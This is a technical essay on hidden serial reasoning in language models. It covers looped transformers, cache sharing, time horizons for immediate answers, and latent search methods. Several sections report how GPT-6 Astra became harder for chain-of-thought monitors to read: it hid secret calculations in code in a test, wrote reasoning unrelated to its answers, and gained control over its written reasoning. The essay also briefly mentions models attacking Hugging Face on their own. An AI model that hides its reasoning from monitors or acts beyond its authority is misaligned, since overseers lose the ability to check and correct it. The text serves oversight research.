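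The size of the effect is less certain, since a 32-layer model offers 496 pairs of layers to try. Tirosh and colleagues cite the result as a reason for adding latent feedback, but the experiment returns the state to the same position, whereas latent feedback would return it at the next one. These prompts call for the answer immediately, so the feedback would arrive too late unless the model wrote something else first. An ordinary model that can write more than the answer can simply write "John Lennon" first. Biran and colleagues expect written reasoning to work far better than copying states.

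### Storing a plan and revising it

The rhyme experiments show models storing a plan and reading it later, which attention can do without any path from later layers back to earlier ones. Maar and colleagues found the parts of Gemma 2 9B that read the plan. When they steered the model at the line break in layer 27, most of the effect went through two attention heads, one in layer 30 and one in layer 31. In four couplets, replacing only these two heads' outputs in an unsteered model with their outputs under steering reproduced 59% to 93% of the effect on the next word. Both heads attended to the end of the first line throughout the second, but they made a substantial difference at only a few words, usually late in the line.

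A plan stored like this can guide any number of words. Revising it is harder, because each revision has to happen in a higher layer than the last. If the head in layer 30 retrieves "rabbit" and the layers above change the plan to "habit", then at the next word that head still cannot read the new choice.

A change of plan therefore does not by itself show that a model revises its plans in hidden states. Claude 3.5 Haiku had both "rabbit" and "habit" available at the line break, so it could switch between them by selecting the other stored option. A model can also work out a new plan from the words it has written so far, without using the old plan. In a series of revisions, each version depends on what the model concluded about the previous one.

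To find such a series, an experimenter could read the plan at each position and then alter it at one of them. If the model is revising its plan, the next version should change to match, even when the experimenter blocks attention to all older versions. The experimenter would also have to fix the model's output so that the change could not pass through the words it writes. In an ordinary transformer, each new version should appear in a higher layer than the last, and the series should end by the final layer. A model with latent feedback could continue the series for longer, as LIFT did when it followed more shuffles than an ordinary transformer with the same number of layers. Cutting the feedback at one position should stop the plan from developing further.

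If an ordinary model that could choose its own words revised its plan more times than its layers allow, with each revision depending on the last, some of those revisions must have passed through the text. The experimenter could find the words responsible by replacing words one at a time and checking whether the next version of the plan changed.

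## How much reasoning models do before writing anything

A trained model may perform far fewer sequential steps before the first token than its layers allow. To test this, researchers ask a model for an immediate answer and compare the problems it gets right with the time people need to solve them. Until the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models could solve problems that take a person about three minutes. GPT-6 Astra, which the company released in September, seemed to solve problems that take half an hour, and a report that it had an unusual architecture started a dispute about the cause of the improvement.

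### Time horizons for immediate answers

A no-chain-of-thought time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which a model that answers immediately succeeds half the time. Gould and colleagues estimated it in their 2026 paper Think Fast. Their benchmarks include arithmetic, chess puzzles, science questions and the detection of sabotage in computer code. Most require a single-token answer, so the model has to finish in one pass. A few require longer output, such as a program, and a model may do some of the work as it writes.

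After correcting the scores for lucky guesses, the researchers fit a curve in which success falls as tasks take people longer:

$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^k}$$

Here $t$ is the time a person needs, $h$ is the time horizon and $k$ sets how steeply success falls. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* (2026), which applies the method to a newer model, gives GPT-5.5 a horizon of 3.0 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval of 50 seconds to 62 minutes. According to Subramani's *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* (2026), horizons had doubled about once a year before Astra.

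Three minutes of human work doesn't correspond to any fixed number of serial steps in a model. A person multiplies two long numbers digit by digit, while a model can compute many of the partial products at once. A model's weights may also already store a fact that a person would have to work out.

Gould and colleagues also compared open-weight models with different numbers of layers. They estimated that the time horizon doubles with 1.3 times as many layers, which implies that twice as many layers would make it about six times as long. They have little confidence in the exact figure because the models also differed in several other ways. For example, deeper models usually have more parameters, which may account for some of the improvement.

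When a model can write a chain of thought, it doesn't seem to work out the whole answer before it starts writing. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (Xu et al., 2026) found that hidden states early in the chain contain a rough idea of the final answer, but not a precise plan for reaching it. On tasks that combine several steps, the answer became clearly readable only near the end of the chain.

### The report of a looped design

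About two days before Astra's release on September 3, 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* (2026) reported that the model uses recurrent depth, another name for the looped transformer.

Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model*, describes the alarm that followed. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines" in the industry. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, called the design "potentially reckless". He pointed out that after several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face on their own in July, investigators had needed the models' chains of thought to reconstruct what happened.

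Several experts worried less about Astra than about the precedent, since competitors might go further than OpenAI. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, urged Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, to lead work on an industry standard with technical specifications.

Pachocki replied to the report within hours, writing that the depth of the computation graph in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Pachocki agreed that chain-of-thought monitoring was becoming less reliable, but for reasons "not contingent on architecture changes", and said OpenAI would share more about the architecture later. Raschka reproduces the statement in an article on looped transformers.

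A looped model loops before each token it writes, and it can still use those tokens to write a chain of thought. Astra writes one, and OpenAI tested how well monitors can use it. Part of the alarm came from misunderstanding how looping works. Kahn describes a looped model as one whose only readable output is its final answer.

### What OpenAI reported about Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) confirms that Astra can do far more without a chain of thought than earlier models, even when it has to answer immediately with a number. The UK's AI Security Institute measured a time horizon of 30.9 minutes on competition mathematics, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model. The institute warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its figure.

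At the earlier rate of one doubling a year, an increase of this size would have taken about three years. By the rough rule from Think Fast, it would require 2.3 times as many layers. Pachocki's statement doesn't rule out an increase in depth that large. A model with half of GPT-4's depth and a model with twice its depth are both within a factor of two of GPT-4, but the second is four times as deep as the first. OpenAI gave no separate figure for Sol.

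Astra was also harder to monitor. In OpenAI's tests, a monitor model read Astra's chain of thought and answered a question about what Astra had done, such as whether a hint had influenced it. The monitor did worse with Astra than with Sol for most lengths of reasoning. OpenAI attributes most of the gap to Astra's shorter chains, some of which were nearly empty, and the gap mostly closed when the chains were long. In Korbak and colleagues' terms, both the propensity and the necessity to write reasoning down had fallen.

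Astra still needed to write out long calculations, however. OpenAI chose math problems that took Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve, then asked it to solve them secretly during a programming task and hide the answers in its code. Astra solved some of them, but a monitor that checked the whole record for irrelevant mathematics caught it every time. Astra evidently could not fit these calculations into its hidden states or disguise them as something else.

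On easier questions, Astra's written reasoning can have nothing to do with the answer. In one test, OpenAI asked it which official was called the "masked man on the white horse" and told it to think about anything except the question. Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and still answered correctly. In reasoning chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed instructions about the form or content of its reasoning 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol.

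OpenAI is "quite confident" that architectural changes did not cause this increase in control over the chain of thought. That assurance does not cover the model's ability to work without one, although the company found that the two are correlated. The launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, attributes the loss of monitorability to the model's greater control on simple tasks and its ability to solve problems in fewer written steps. The *Safety overview* (2026) says the company is still investigating the findings.

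*Astra is hard to monitor* (2026) argues that general progress cannot explain the whole change. Given Astra's other abilities, the trend would have predicted a time horizon of five to nine minutes. OpenAI researchers had also found in March that reinforcement learning reduces a model's control over its chain of thought, but Astra's control increased during reinforcement learning. This suggests that something about the training changed, but doesn't identify the change.

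At Astra's release, OpenAI had not published how many layers the model has, how many times it runs them, or how it arranges its cache. It was also uncertain whether Astra loops its layers at all. Kahn reports that OpenAI researchers said they had limited their use of looping, which implies that Astra uses it. Raschka considers looping highly likely but notes that OpenAI has not confirmed it and that a factor of two in depth could also come from ordinary layers.

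### How large the jump was

The Think Fast benchmarks were too easy to measure Astra properly. It scored at least 98% on ten of the 37, and the suite has too few long tasks to show where its success rate drops. The estimate therefore depends on how the researchers account for the missing long tasks.

| Benchmarks included | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| All 31 with single-token answers | 2.5 hours |
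| The same 31, plus ten imaginary ones on which Astra scores zero | 19 minutes |
| Only those that Astra has not nearly solved | 9.2 minutes |

The first estimate is unstable because the fitted curve is almost flat, with $k$ at about 0.28. At that value, a model that solves half the tasks of one length still solves 35% of tasks ten times as long. Adding the imaginary benchmarks, whose tasks take 2 to 96 hours, makes the curve steeper. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* gives a final range of 8 minutes to 1 hour, with 15 to 40 minutes most likely.

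One reader objected that the upper end of the range comes from the assumption that Astra would fail every longer task. Nobody has tested this, and Astra might well solve half of the tasks that take people two to four hours. The reader preferred to say that Astra's time horizon is not well defined but is probably above eight minutes. That seems the safer conclusion, and eight minutes is still well above 3.0 minutes.

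The scores on individual benchmarks are more informative.

| Task, answered immediately | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Causal reasoning | 44% | 100% |
| Chains of up to ten lookups | 63% | 100% |
| ARC-AGI-1, visual pattern puzzles | 28% | 92% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen, a number puzzle | 3% | 15% |

A model could score perfectly on ten chained lookups in fewer than ten serial steps by using the shortcut that Sanford and colleagues found. Sudoku and KenKen are closer to iterative search, since people often solve them by trying a number, following the consequences and undoing it if it fails. Astra remained poor at both, but its score on a set of logic puzzles rose from 3% to 35%.

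Astra could also do more work in parallel when given extra input. Adding 500 filler numbers after the problem raised its score on competition mathematics by another 12 points.

### Questions with several steps

Subramani at first suspected Astra had seen the test problems in training and so wrote new questions that chain several facts together. Astra and Sol each answered 24 prompts at least 20 times, and OpenAI's software reported no reasoning tokens for any answer.

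One group of prompts asks for a chemical element. To answer, the model has to find the inventor a city's airport is named after, count the letters in the inventor's surname and name the element whose atomic number equals that count. The prompts differ in how they identify the city.

| How the question identifies the city | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The farthest-downstream capital on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
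| The farthest-downstream capital on the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with "the birth city of Albert Einstein" in place of Ulm | 20% | 0% |

Astra almost certainly knows where Einstein was born, so the drop from 62% to 20% probably comes from the extra step. We would expect such a drop if the model sometimes runs out of layers before it reaches the last fact. Subramani estimates Astra's limit at roughly four or five steps when some facts are fairly obscure, and Sol's at two or three. People who know the facts could answer these questions in under two minutes, so a time horizon of half an hour in mathematics doesn't apply to every kind of reasoning.

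Because the questions are new, contamination probably doesn't explain this result, though the 30.9 minutes in mathematics could still be inflated. Subramani also finds greater intelligence an unsatisfying explanation, because some mechanism, possibly looping, has to let Astra retrieve and combine more facts in one pass.

### What looping adds

Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open-weight model that Raschka uses as an example, has 22 layers. It runs the hidden states through the whole stack twice before producing each token, which is equivalent to using 44 layers whose upper half has the same weights as the lower half.

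Number the 44 runs in order and write $n$ for the run. The rule of access then has the same form as in an ordinary transformer:

$$h_t^{n}=F_n\left(h_1^{n-1},\dots,h_t^{n-1}\right),\qquad F_{n+22}=F_n$$

Layer 1 operates on run 1 and again on run 23, with the same weights. On run 1, it can attend only to the embeddings of earlier positions. On run 23, it attends to what those positions had computed by the end of run 22, because the model stores separate keys and values for each loop. Looping therefore adds computation at each position, but a result from run 44 at one position still has to go through a sampled token to reach run 1 at the next.

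Within a column, though, looping gives the model a second chance to look up a fact, which extra layers may not. Biran and colleagues created this kind of chance by hand when they copied late hidden states back to earlier layers. A model that works out only in layer 15 what to look up can still use a fact stored in layer 10, because it reaches that layer again on the next loop. A looped model could therefore chain more facts than an ordinary model of the same depth, as Subramani suggests. If so, a limit on depth would be less reassuring than it appears.

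Other experiments fit this explanation. Raschka describes a 2025 study in which looping barely changed how much a model could memorize but improved its performance on multi-step math problems. Looping gives the model more opportunities to use the facts it already has.

Adding loops brings diminishing returns. Nanbeige's developers found that a third loop brought little improvement and made training slower and less stable. Ouro, a ByteDance model, runs 48 layers four times. Huginn, a research model from Geiping and colleagues (2025), can run its looped layers 64 times. Its score on one test of everyday reasoning leveled off after about eight loops, but math and programming problems benefited from more.

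Looping probably reduces compute by less than the press coverage suggested. Kahn cites studies in which looped models matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. A September 2026 study that Raschka reviews compared the two designs at equal compute per token, parameter count and cache size, and estimated that looping reduces training compute by 7% to 18%.

### When loops share a cache

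Storing separate keys and values for every loop takes a lot of memory. With 64 loops, each looped layer has to store 64 sets per token. Geiping and colleagues therefore tried giving Huginn a fixed number of cache slots and reusing them in rotation. With five slots, loops 1 and 6 use the same slot, as do loops 2 and 7.

This opens the path between positions that Sheffield and colleagues warned about. If the model runs ten loops per token, loop 1 at the second position reads keys and values computed after five loops at the first. The model can build on them for five more loops before loop 6 stores the result in the same slot. Each new token adds another five loops, so after 1,000 tokens the longest path runs through about 5,000 loops, instead of the ten that separate caches would allow. Geiping and colleagues themselves pointed out that this makes the computation deeper than the number of loops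 per token.

The path is available only when the model processes tokens one at a time. Software normally processes a prompt in parallel, running loop 1 at every position before starting loop 2. When loop 1 reads its slot, no later loop has overwritten anything, so within the prompt each loop reads only results from the same loop. Ordinary parallel training works the same way, so it would give a model no direct signal to use the path, and the model could end up making little use of it.

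Nobody has shown that Astra shares its cache between loops. Raschka reports that Nanbeige's developers tried sharing and found that it halved the cache but made the model worse, so they released the version with separate caches. A company might still accept a worse model to save memory. But there is no evidence that Astra's depth grows with every token, and if it did, Pachocki's assurance would be badly misleading.

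### LatentMathBench

LatentMathBench is designed to test for long hidden calculations of this kind. Each problem is a randomly generated program that sets a few variables and then changes them line by line, with instructions such as "b = b - d". The model must reply with only the final value of one variable. Its developer told the models not to reason and checked that they used no reasoning tokens.

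At a 50% success rate, Astra could handle programs about four times as long as GPT-5.6 Sol could, and seven times as long as GPT-4 could. The developer concluded that the depth of the computation graph, however OpenAI defines it, is a poor guide to how much serial reasoning a model can do without writing.

The length of a program overstates the number of serial steps, however. In one 20-line sample with four variables, only 11 lines affect the answer. For example, line 16 sets d to "b - 2", which overwrites whatever earlier lines did to d. Within those 11 lines, the longest chain in which each operation needs the result of the one before is eight operations.

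The developer also found that Astra could predict the results of some long single-variable programs without carrying out every step. This is possible because multiplication and division make some results more likely than others. The product of two random whole numbers is even three times out of four, and dividing by ten and rounding down gives the same result for ten different inputs. A model can therefore guess well from the last few lines, and many earlier mistakes don't change the final result.

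A second version of the benchmark avoids these operations. One set of programs only swaps values. Another uses addition, subtraction and XOR, which compares two numbers bit by bit and writes a 1 wherever they differ. These operations can produce any value, so a model can infer much less from the last few lines. All the models did worse, but Astra still handled programs roughly three times as long as the other models could, so guessing of this kind doesn't explain its lead.

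A model could still take a different kind of shortcut by combining steps in pairs. This works for a series of swaps because each swap is a shuffle. It also works for the one-variable programs if their numbers stay within a fixed range, since adding or XORing a constant only rearranges the possible values. The model would get the exact answer in far fewer serial steps than the program has lines.

A threefold lead is thus compatible with a modest difference in depth. In He and colleagues' small models, doubling the layers more than tripled the number of rearrangements a model could follow. Those models were trained only on this task, so their figures don't transfer directly to Astra, but they show that the number of steps a model can follow can grow faster than its depth. Better training could also teach Astra to use layers that earlier models wasted.

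Cache sharing is a less likely explanation because the whole program is in the prompt and the model's first token is already the answer. Unless OpenAI's software processes even short prompts piece by piece, no late loop could have passed its results to an early loop at a later position.

The order of the text may explain why models manage more steps here than on Subramani's questions. A program starts with known values, so the model can work on each line at the position where it appears. In the question about Einstein's birthplace, the fact needed for all the other steps comes at the end of a long description, so most of the computation has to happen at the final positions.

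### Telling depth, training and shortcuts apart

OpenAI could settle part of the dispute by disclosing how many layers Astra and Sol each have, how many loops each runs per token in training and in use, and whether different loops share cache slots. It would also have to define "depth of the computation graph" and say whether the figure covers one token or a whole answer. To judge the role of training, outsiders would need to know whether OpenAI rewarded short chains of thought or trained the model to answer hard problems immediately.

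The most direct test of depth would run Astra's existing weights with fewer loops. Removing a loop from a model that always trained with it could make it worse at every task, so the test needs a comparison task that requires little depth, such as the dial with 60 positions. If the model still followed the dial but lost track of rearrangements much sooner, the missing depth would be the likely reason. OpenAI could also train two otherwise identical models of equal depth, one looped and one with distinct layers, to test whether reusing weights helps in itself.

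Training doesn't change the architecture, so the company could test the effect of training by comparing saved copies of Astra from different stages. It has already tracked how control over the chain of thought increased during reinforcement learning. If the ability to answer without a chain of thought rose along the same curve, training must account for at least that part of the increase.

People outside OpenAI can test for guessing. They could take a long program, change one starting value that affects the answer, and ask for both results. A model that carries out the program should get both right about as often as its general accuracy predicts. A model that relies on the last few lines will often give the same answer twice. To detect the exact kind of shortcut, they could compare programs that have the same number of relevant lines but whose longest chains differ in length, using operations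 that don't combine easily.

Cache sharing would show up most clearly in tokens the model generates itself. OpenAI could force Astra to write a fixed series of dots, which carry no information, and then ask for the result of a long calculation. With separate caches, the longest calculation the model can do should stop growing after some number of dots, while with shared slots it could continue to grow if the model had learned to use them. OpenAI could also run a test that doesn't depend on what the model has learned, by deleting the cache after a long answer and rebuilding it from the text in one parallel pass. Separate caches would be the same after rebuilding, apart from rounding, but shared ones would differ because early loops can't read the results of later loops in a parallel pass.

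## How a search runs when its steps are spread over many tokens

The programs and lookup chains used to test Astra fix every step in advance. In a search, the model also has to choose each next step based on what it has found so far.

One common method is best-first search. The searcher keeps a list of open options, which it has found but not yet explored, and scores each one by how promising it looks. Each round, it takes the highest-scoring option, works out what that option leads to, scores the results and adds them to the list. A route planner can search a road map this way, and a chess program can search lines of play.

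### One search with 20 open options

Suppose a model has 48 layers and its prompt describes a problem with 20 open options. Interpreting and scoring the options takes the first 30 layers, and each round of the search then takes six more. These figures are invented, but other figures would give much the same comparison.

The model computes the 20 scores at layer 30, so only layers 31 and above can use them, at this position or any later one. The model can finish the search in the remaining layers, write the scores out as tokens so that they are available from the first layer, or recompute them from the text.

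If the model has to answer immediately, layers 31 to 48 have room for three rounds:

$$\frac{48-30}{6}=3$$

If the model writes 100 dots before it answers, every new column can read the scores from layer 31 up. The first round could take place at one dot, the second at the next and the third at the one after that, but the total would stay at three because the rounds would still use up layers 31 to 36, 37 to 42 and 43 to 48.

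But the dots can make each round wider. If every option leads to five others, the model could explore all 20 at once and get 100 new options, then 500, then 2,500. It would cover every option three rounds deep instead of following only the best one. The dots may also speed up the scoring. If different columns score different options and finish by layer 24, there is room for a fourth round.

The model can continue the search by writing down each choice. Choosing one of 20 options takes $\log_2 20\approx4.3$ bits, which fits easily in a token. Once the model has written the number of the chosen option, the next column can start on that option from layer 1. Its lower 30 layers work out what the option leads to and score the results. Layer 31 then compares the new scores with the 19 old ones, which are still in the cache, and the layers above pick the next option. Each round uses one token. After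 100 rounds the list has grown to 420 options, and naming one of them takes 8.7 bits, which still fits in a token.

This works only if the lower layers can determine what the chosen option is. If the model computed the option in its upper layers and never described it, either the note must describe it or the lower layers must reconstruct it from the choices that led to it.

The old scores also have to stay valid. Suppose that in every round, exploring one option reveals an obstacle that changes all the other scores. Each revision is then computed several layers higher than the last, and after three revisions the model has to write out the whole list. Twenty scores of 16 bits each take 320 bits, so even a perfect code would need 20 tokens per list, and a hundred tokens can hold five such lists. With three rounds before the first list and three after each one, the model completes 18 rounds.

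With latent feedback, the model doesn't need to write out the list, because 320 bits are a small part of what a hidden state can hold. If the lower layers still need to work out the options from the text, each position adds three rounds, so 100 positions add 300. If the returned state contains enough for the first layers to continue the search immediately, the 48 layers at each position have room for eight rounds. The visible tokens could all be dots. Wang and colleagues point out that earlier states also stay in the cache, whereas a recurrent network overwrites its state at every step. A search with latent feedback could therefore go back to an older version of its list.

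| What the model writes before answering | Rounds if old scores stay valid | Rounds if every round changes all scores |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 3 |
| 100 dots | 3 | 3 |
| 100 tokens of notes | About 100 | 18 |
| 100 dots, with latent feedback | About 300 | About 300 |

These are limits set by the wiring, and a trained model may manage far fewer rounds.

### Where a shortcut weakens the limit

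The count assumes that each round must wait for the one before, which isn't always true. If each round only adds fixed amounts to the scores, and the model can work out those amounts from its notes, an attention layer can add up the changes from all rounds together. The lower layers can then recompute the current scores however long the search has run, and the model never has to write the list. But if the size of a change depends on the scores at that moment, the model has to go through the changes in order.

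The shortcut for chained lookups also works for following a chain of links, such as 1→2, 2→3 and 3→4. A model can join neighboring stretches of the chain at many positions at once, so the stretches at least double in length with every layer. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning Tasks with Information Propagation Rules* that a model with $L$ attention layers can follow between about $2^{L-1}$ and $3^{L-1}$ links in one pass, which is four to nine links for three layers and more than 100,000 for 18. The hidden states must be large enough to store the stretches, and the three-layer models in their experiments needed wide hidden states.

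A search can use this shortcut if a small table describes what happens in a round. With 20 options, the table would have 20 entries if the next option depended only on the current one, and the model could combine two copies into a table for two rounds, then four, then eight. In a best-first search, the next option also depends on which options the model has already explored. There are $2^{20}$ possible sets of explored options, so the table would need about a million entries.

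A model can also avoid a long search by testing every possibility at once. Countdown is a number game in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. With four numbers, the player picks one of six pairs and one of four operations, then one of three pairs and an operation, then an operation for the last pair. This gives

$$(6\times4)\times(3\times4)\times(1\times4)=1{,}152$$

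possible paths, the figure that Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025) give in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*. A model could in principle test one path at each of 1,152 blank positions, and no path has more than three operations in a row. Five numbers allow 46,080 paths but add only one operation to each. A hard Sudoku has about 60 empty squares, and the choice for one square limits the choices for others. Its paths are far too numerous to test together.

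### Searches written out in full

Researchers have trained small models to write out entire searches, including the dead ends. *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) gives an example from Countdown, with the numbers 2, 3 and 5 and the target 10. The search first multiplies 2 by 5, which gives 10 but leaves the 3 unused. Adding or subtracting the 3 gives 13 or 7, so the search returns to the start. It multiplies 2 by 3, finds only 11 and 1, and returns again. Then it adds 2 and 3 to get 5, and adds the other 5 to reach 10. The text restates the available numbers at every step, so the model can continue from it without any result from its upper layers.

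Searchformer, a model from Meta, learned from records of A-star, a form of best-first search that scores each option by the cost of reaching it plus an estimate of the remaining cost. In *Beyond A\**, Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) wrote every addition to the list and every choice from it as a line of tokens that included both costs. These lines are like the notes in the worked example that use the most tokens, which record the scores as well as the choice.

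The records made the output 10 to 100 times longer, but models trained on them found the best route through a maze more often than larger models trained only on solutions. In more than 90% of test mazes, they reproduced a record thousands of tokens long without error. The researchers then had a model write many searches for each problem, kept the shorter ones that still found the best plan, and trained it on those. The final model solved 93.7% of new Sokoban puzzles, in which a worker pushes boxes onto marked squares, and used up to 26.8% fewer steps than A-star, the method it had first learned to copy.

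In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained a model on Countdown searches that left more of the work unwritten. The records included the available numbers, the steps tried and the returns to earlier points, but not the scores that had guided the search, so the model had to work out in its hidden states which step looked promising. It solved 51% of new problems, compared with 26% for a model trained only on correct solutions, even though 43% of the searches it learned from had failed. It also wrote much more per problem, so we can't tell from this comparison whether searching was the best use of the extra tokens.

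Qin and colleagues tested this with equal compute. One model wrote a single long search, while another wrote many independent solutions and got credit if any of them was right. Independent attempts did better on Countdown and the written search did better on Sudoku, as the structures of the two problems would suggest. They also found a problem with the training on Countdown, where the searching model copied the inefficient order of the searches it had learned from. The other model, which had seen only solutions, usually needed fewer than ten attempts.

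They then removed the last step before each dead end from the training records, so that the model had to work it out internally. The model could still search, and it now did about as well as the one that made independent attempts. So a model with only 17 million parameters could compute at least one step per path within its layers. Reinforcement learning further improved the searching models, which found strategies that weren't in their training data.

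### Backtracking in reasoning models

Large reasoning models also backtrack and try another approach, usually in ordinary prose. *How Much Backtracking is Enough?* (2025) defines backtracking as a move from the current state of a solution to an earlier one. This move needs very little information, because a few words can direct attention to the earlier state.

A single opening word can determine whether a model searches in this way. According to *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026), models trained on a mix of direct and backtracking solutions started to backtrack when their reasoning began with "Okay" or "Alright", but reasoned without backtracking when it began with "Let" or "To". Backtracking helped with mathematics but hurt on factual questions, and the models often defaulted to the wrong style. Which style they used depended more on irrelevant features of the wording than on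 the structure of the problem.

The number of times a model backtracks in its written reasoning is a poor measure of how much progress its search is making. *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026) examined 6,000 solutions that Qwen3-8B wrote to 60 AIME problems. Wrong solutions contained more revisions than correct ones, and more late bursts of them. This doesn't mean that revising made the answers worse, since hard problems may cause both the revisions and the errors.

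### Many paths in one continuous thought

A model that searches in writing must either follow one path at a time or write tokens for each path it keeps open. A hidden state might hold many paths at once. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduced Coconut, an early attempt to use this possibility. After reading the question, the model feeds back its last hidden state instead of a token for a fixed number of steps. Each of these states is called a continuous thought. The researchers started with GPT-2 and a set of written solutions, then replaced the written steps with continuous thoughts a few at a time.

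Each question in their main test, ProsQA, lists facts about invented categories, such as "Every dax is a wug", and asks which of two categories someone belongs to. The facts form a network with many dead ends. The table also includes GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems.

| Method | ProsQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 77.5% | 42.9% |
| Immediate answer | 76.7% | 16.5% |
| Coconut | 97.0% | 34.1% |
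| Same gradual training, with pause tokens as thoughts | 96.6% | 24.1% |
| Same gradual training, with no thoughts | 95.5% | 21.6% |

Hao and colleagues interpreted the thoughts as a breadth-first search, which explores all options at one distance before moving further out. When they made the model continue in words after one thought, it spread its probability over several categories, with 0.33 on the most likely one. After a second thought, it gave a probability of 0.87 to a category that followed from one of the others. The model apparently tracked several paths at first and then narrowed them down.

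But the last two rows are hard to reconcile with this explanation of the ProsQA score. Pause tokens feed nothing back from the top layer, yet with the same training they did almost as well. On GSM8K, the thoughts scored ten points higher than pause tokens, so the feedback did seem to matter there.

Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, removed the thoughts from four models trained this way, and accuracy on ProsQA fell by at most one percentage point. The final answer was already the leading candidate at the first thought, so the models had probably found it while reading the question and then just kept it.

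### A proof for graphs, and models that match it

Even so, continuous thoughts can in principle run a breadth-first search. Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, proved this for a network of points joined by one-way links, where the model must decide which of two points it can reach from a given start. Their transformer has only two layers. In the first, attention gathers the start and end of each link into one position. In the second, the current thought attends to every link that starts from a point it already contains, and adds the points at the other end. A feedforward part then removes noise and gives all the points equal weight. After $c$ steps the thought is

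$$t_c=\frac{1}{\sqrt{|V_c|}}\sum_{v\in V_c}u_v$$

where $V_c$ is the set of points within $c$ links of the start, and $u_v$ is the vector for point $v$. Each thought extends all the paths by one link, so the number of thoughts needed is at most the network's diameter, the longest of the shortest routes between its points.

With ordinary tokens and a fixed number of layers, the number of steps in the best known method grows with the square of the number of points. For 100 points, that is on the order of 10,000 steps, compared with at most 99 thoughts. But nobody has proved that written reasoning needs so many steps, and Zhu and colleagues list this as an open question. They also cite a result that transformers can solve the problem without any thoughts if the number of layers grows with the logarithm of the network's size. Those transformers do the search in parallel, which two layers are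 too few to do.

The thoughts have an advantage because each one is a vector, which can hold more information than a sampled token. Recording which of 100 points the search has reached takes up to 100 bits, and in the proof, each point has its own direction in the vector space. A token that names one point carries fewer than seven bits.

Small models trained from scratch seem to learn this method. Zhu and colleagues' two-layer model solved nearly all ProsQA questions that need three or four steps, while a 12-layer model that reasoned in words solved 83%. The two-layer model's thoughts resembled the vectors of the points within reach, especially those it had just reached. When Rizvi-Martel and colleagues removed the thoughts from a similar two-layer model, accuracy fell from 94.5% to 13.8%. Guessing between the two candidates would give 50%, so the removal must also have disrupted the model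 in another way. With the same number of parameters, a wide two-layer model reached 96% and a narrow 12-layer one reached 72%, as expected if the thoughts need room for many points.

There is less evidence of this in larger models. Kshirsagar (2026), in *The Weight of Silence*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model to play chess with continuous thoughts. Replacing the thoughts with random noise, or with the same vector for every board position, did not change its play. Reinforcement learning raised its share of legal moves from 48% to 61%, but the improvement came from the weights and did not depend on what the thoughts contained.

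*Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a more positive result from multiple-choice questions. In 32% of cases, the model favored one answer for at least three hidden steps and then switched to another for at least three. Accuracy was 34% higher in those cases, and the model usually abandoned the wrong answer that most resembled the question. The model seems to be correcting a first impression, but it could also be gradually weighing the same few answers, which requires much less than a search that generates new options.

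### Soft tokens that follow one path

A simpler way to keep several options open is to feed back a soft token, the average of the possible next tokens' embeddings weighted by their probabilities. This requires no extra training. But in *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025) found that three 32-billion-parameter models averaged two to six points lower across eight tests with soft tokens than with ordinary sampling.

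Given a mixture of tokens, the models made nearly the same next prediction as if they had received only the most likely one. When the researchers mixed 60% of one token with 40% of another, both continuations were visible in the first two or three layers, but then the continuation of the 40% token faded. The model therefore favored the first path even more at the next step. Adding randomness to the mixture weights broke this loop, and the models then did better than with ordinary written reasoning. Randomness helps a search because it sends different attempts down different paths. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey, reports a similar conclusion from Xu and Sato, who found hidden thoughts better for parallel computation and written tokens better for problems that need random sampling.

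Soft tokens often offer few alternatives to explore. In QwQ-32B, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues measured an average entropy of about 0.26 bits in the mixing weights, so most soft tokens were close to a single word. When the models spread the weights more evenly, the alternatives were often prepositions or punctuation marks, not different plans.

However, even an obvious mixture collapses. Backour (2026), in *The Dynamics of Continuous Mixture Collapse in Language Models*, asked models for the color of a mixture such as half "blood", a quarter "grass" and a quarter "sky". On average, they gave the largest part's color a probability of 99.5%. On a scale from 0 (the model picks the larger part) to 1 (it preserves the proportions), Qwen3.5-27B scored 0.13. The same network with random weights scored 0.61, so training causes much of the collapse.

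Backour also showed that feeding probabilities back would destroy most mixtures even if the layers preserved them perfectly. Take two options, and let $u$ be the share of the first minus the share of the second. In the simplest case, each step changes it to

$$u_{t+1}=\tanh\!\left(\frac{L\,u_t}{2}\right)$$

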